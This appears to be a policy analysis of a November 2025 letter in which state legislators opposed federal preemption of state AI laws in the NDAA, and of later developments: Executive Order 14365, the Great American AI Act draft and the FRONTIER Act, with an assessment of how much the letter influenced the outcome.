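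Eight of the ten signers named from West Virginia and Ohio were Republicans. The two states are not representative, since Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 73 nationally, but they are evidence that the Republican signers were more than a token few from swing districts.

Several other legislators spoke out that November, but it is unclear whether they signed the letter. *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*, a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes Guffey and Larson, who led the June letter, on the NDAA plan. Guffey said that two years earlier no one would have thought a chatbot would "coach kids to take their lives", and that lawmakers who now knew this were still considering a moratorium. Larson was more concerned about where decisions would be made, warning that power could pass from state legislatures to a federal government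 increasingly entangled with large technology firms, mostly out of public view.

The same statement quotes two Michigan representatives, the Republican Matthew Bierlein and the Democrat Penelope Tsernoglou. Bierlein said he and Tsernoglou had recently urged their colleagues to send Congress a bipartisan message against preemption. He may have meant the November letter, in which case legislators helped ARI recruit signers. He cited two Michigan laws that make it a crime to create or distribute sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and let victims sue, and said he saw no justification for Congress to override laws that were already working.

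## What happened to the preemption proposal, and did the letter matter?

Republican leaders gave up on putting preemption in the NDAA eight days after the legislators sent their letter. On Tuesday, December 2, 2025, Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he said they were "still looking at other places", according to Insurance Journal. The talks had apparently continued until very late, since Thune said earlier that day that the White House was still working with members of both chambers on a version that "preserves states' rights", and that both sides were "kind of dug in". According to The Daily Signal, citing Politico, Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he had heard that the idea had "lost its momentum" and did not have enough support.

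Rogers's committee released the compromise text on the night of December 7, MeriTalk reported, and it did not preempt state AI laws. (The Congressional Research Service gives the date as December 8.) The House passed the bill that week, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The Senate approved it on December 17, according to *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm WilmerHale, and it became law before the end of the month.

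On AI, the enacted law requires the Defense Department to build a framework for assessing its major AI systems, and it creates a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI. It also bars the department from using models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and restricts American investment in Chinese AI. Kraus (2026) explains these provisions in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

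The negotiators also dropped a proposal that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. WilmerHale notes that the White House reportedly opposed that provision strongly. So the administration kept one AI provision out of the bill but failed to get preemption in. Blocking a disputed provision is usually easier than adding one in this kind of negotiation, which helped the opponents of preemption regardless of any letters they sent.

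### The evidence on the letter's influence

ARI credited the opposition with the outcome. In the group's release, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie wrote that the proposal had faced a backlash from a bipartisan coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and other advocates. Carson said the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back" and that Congress had "gotten the message". The release mentions the legislators' letter and separate letters from faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions.

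ARI did not claim that the legislators' letter was decisive. But ARI is an advocacy group describing its own victory, and it did not name any member of Congress whom the coalition persuaded.

No member of Congress appears to have cited the November letter in public, although it is hard to rule out a floor speech or a remark to a local newspaper. The closest reference is in a November 20 appeal to Democratic colleagues, in which Markey and Warren (2025) wrote that governors, attorneys general, state lawmakers and advocates had made the danger of a moratorium clear "earlier this year". They wrote this four days before the November letter, so they must have meant the opposition to the summer's moratorium, which included the legislators' June letter. The June letter may therefore have influenced the NDAA debate more than the November one.

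The timing also suggests that the letter had limited influence. Scalise made his announcement only eight days after the letter, with Thanksgiving in between. By November 24, Markey and Warren were already urging Democrats to oppose the defense bill over the proposal, and Thune had said that states should keep some role.

More important, the people with the most power over the text had their own objections. According to Insurance Journal, Sacks pushed for the AI language despite resistance from lawmakers on the defense committees in both chambers. The reporting does not explain why they resisted. Committee leaders probably did not want an issue outside their jurisdiction to endanger a bill they had spent months negotiating.

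The risk was real because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from the other side. Democrats might not have carried out the threat, since voting against a defense bill is politically damaging, but the negotiators had to take it seriously.

Republicans were also divided. WilmerHale concluded that the measure had too little support in either party, and described Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as staunchly opposed. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called it "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, also named Governor Sanders of Arkansas and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia as opponents. Greene objected on federalism grounds that had little to do with AI itself.

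The Washington Stand article quotes the legislators' letter in its account of the Republican backlash. This shows that the letter reached a conservative audience, but not that it influenced anyone's vote.

### Other letters in the same week

The legislators were also competing for attention with several other groups that made much the same request. On November 19, more than 200 organizations, including unions, civil rights groups and parents' groups, had sent Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). That letter was addressed to the party leaders and, by name, to the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees, who were writing the compromise.

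On November 25, 36 attorneys general sent their own letter. They represented 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and those from New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the effort (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025). The signatories included the attorneys general of Louisiana, the home state of Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson, and of Mississippi, Rhode Island and Washington, the home states of three of the four Armed Services leaders. The attorney general of Alabama, Rogers's state, did not sign. This letter probably carried more weight than one from 280 individual legislators, because an attorney general speaks for a whole state and would usually be the official enforcing its AI laws.

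A day later, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO, 2025) wrote to the four party leaders, objecting that supporters were promoting preemption in the name of children's online safety. Its executive director, Doug Robinson, pointed out that 45 states already had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited sexual images of children, and he feared that preemption would weaken states' ability to protect children. His letter suggests that the rumored trade of preemption for child safety rules had not won over state officials.

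No one can isolate the effect of this letter, because so many groups asked for the same thing within about a week. The proposal would probably have failed without it, because a similar coalition had already defeated the summer's moratorium and the main obstacles in November were inside Congress. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, an analysis published soon after Scalise's announcement, attributes the failure to the supporters' decision to open with preemption and no meaningful federal standard. Its list of opponents includes child safety groups, AI safety advocates, figures on the Trump-aligned right such as Steve Bannon, and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders, but not state legislators.

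The letter's 103 Republican signers may still have made it easier for Republicans in Congress to resist a request from the president, because members could say they were siding with state legislators from their own party. The other evidence would not reveal this effect. It is plausible and would fit what Thune said about states' rights, but establishing it would require an account from a negotiator or a senior aide, and none has appeared.

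### Executive Order 14365

Early on Monday, December 8, within hours of the text's release, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he would sign a "ONE RULE" executive order that week, StateScoop reported. He argued that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". He signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. In it he called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group (WLF, 2026).

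The order kept the two main tools of the November draft, the litigation task force and the condition on federal money. The Commerce Department was to review existing state laws and refer some of them to the task force. In a letter opposing the draft, the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025) said the main money at risk was the states' leftover broadband money, known as "non-deployment" BEAD funds.

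Like the draft, the signed order could not override a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and until it does, the state can keep enforcing that law. A state can also accept the loss of broadband money and keep its law. The order could still discourage legislators from passing new bills, particularly in states that need the money, and this may have been much of its purpose.

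Trump also asked for a proposal that Congress create a national framework preempting conflicting state laws. According to WilmerHale, the proposal was not supposed to preempt state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, or states' own purchases of AI. The exemptions for child safety and procurement match concerns in the legislators' letter, but they were not necessarily a response to it, since negotiators had reportedly discussed a child safety exemption in November.

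Besides issuing the order, the administration directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. These efforts don't seem to have worked very well overall. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing the kind of regulation Trump had warned them against.

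### From the White House framework to the June draft

The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination rules for AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework, while legislators in states with leading AI laws criticized it. Senator Blackburn, who had helped remove the moratorium in July 2025, released what MultiState calls the first legislative text for a federal framework. She had never opposed federal rules as such, and her draft included protections for children and consumers.

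Obernolte and Trahan released the first bipartisan proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, on June 4 with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its most contentious clause, which for three years would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but left states free to regulate how people use and deploy models.

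In an explanatory document, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. It also said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

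On June 16, 203 state legislators sent Congress a new letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They repeated some of the language of the November letter, including the phrase "laboratories of democracy" and the offer to collaborate on "thoughtful national policy". The new letter is more specific because they now had a text to criticize. They warned that the clause could reach state laws on AI models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on consumer privacy. They also predicted that companies would use it in court against laws that Congress had not meant to preempt.

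One of the legislators' claims was too strong. They wrote that the draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The draft did contain a framework, which would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and set fines of up to $1 million a day. But the legislators were right that it would not have replaced every state protection the draft would override. California's training data law applies to developers of every size, while the draft would have limited transparency reporting to frontier developers. A federal agency would have written voluntary standards in place of the watermarking mandate.

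The signers came from 42 states. Only 51 of the June 2025 signers returned, but a larger share of the November 2025 signers probably did. Press reports named ten November signers from West Virginia and Ohio, and five of them, including Rucker and Young, signed again. That is a much higher rate of return, though the sample is small and not random.

The organizers were better placed to apply pressure this time because one Democrat, Trahan, was central to the bill. The first name on the letter is Michael Moore, a state senator from Trahan's state, Massachusetts. ARI had already begun running ads there urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Massachusetts progressives were also criticizing her, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House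 Democrat had undercut the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas that it would itself regulate: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The main targets are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on the use and deployment of AI, protections for minors and procurement rules.

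This is close to Bullock's earlier recommendation that Congress preempt only what it regulates. It also meets most of the specific objections in the June letter. State rules on training data, for instance, would apparently survive unless they concerned catastrophic risk.

This sequence is better evidence of the legislators' influence than anything from November 2025, because they objected to specific features of a draft and its sponsors removed most of them five weeks later. But many others had again objected too. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the change had answered the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now backs the bill. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

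Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was only partly satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The first objection is consistent with Carson's criticism that the June draft would turn the existing floor of state law "into a federal ceiling". Narrower preemption would still prevent California or New York from setting stricter rules on catastrophic risk, the subject ARI's funders care about most.

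The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still pending there. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. A year after the letter, Congress had not enacted a general preemption of state AI laws, and the leading proposal was much narrower than the one the legislators had feared.

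### The next defense bill

The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 gave supporters of preemption another chance to use a must-pass bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October 2026. The AI dispute that appeared in opinion columns was about computer chips. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), published on November 17, urged Congress to pass the bill without measures that would harm the American AI chip industry.

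No attempt to add preemption of state AI laws appears to have become public by early December. This gives opponents limited reassurance, because in 2025 Scalise did not reveal his plan until both chambers had passed their bills, and the public never saw the language.
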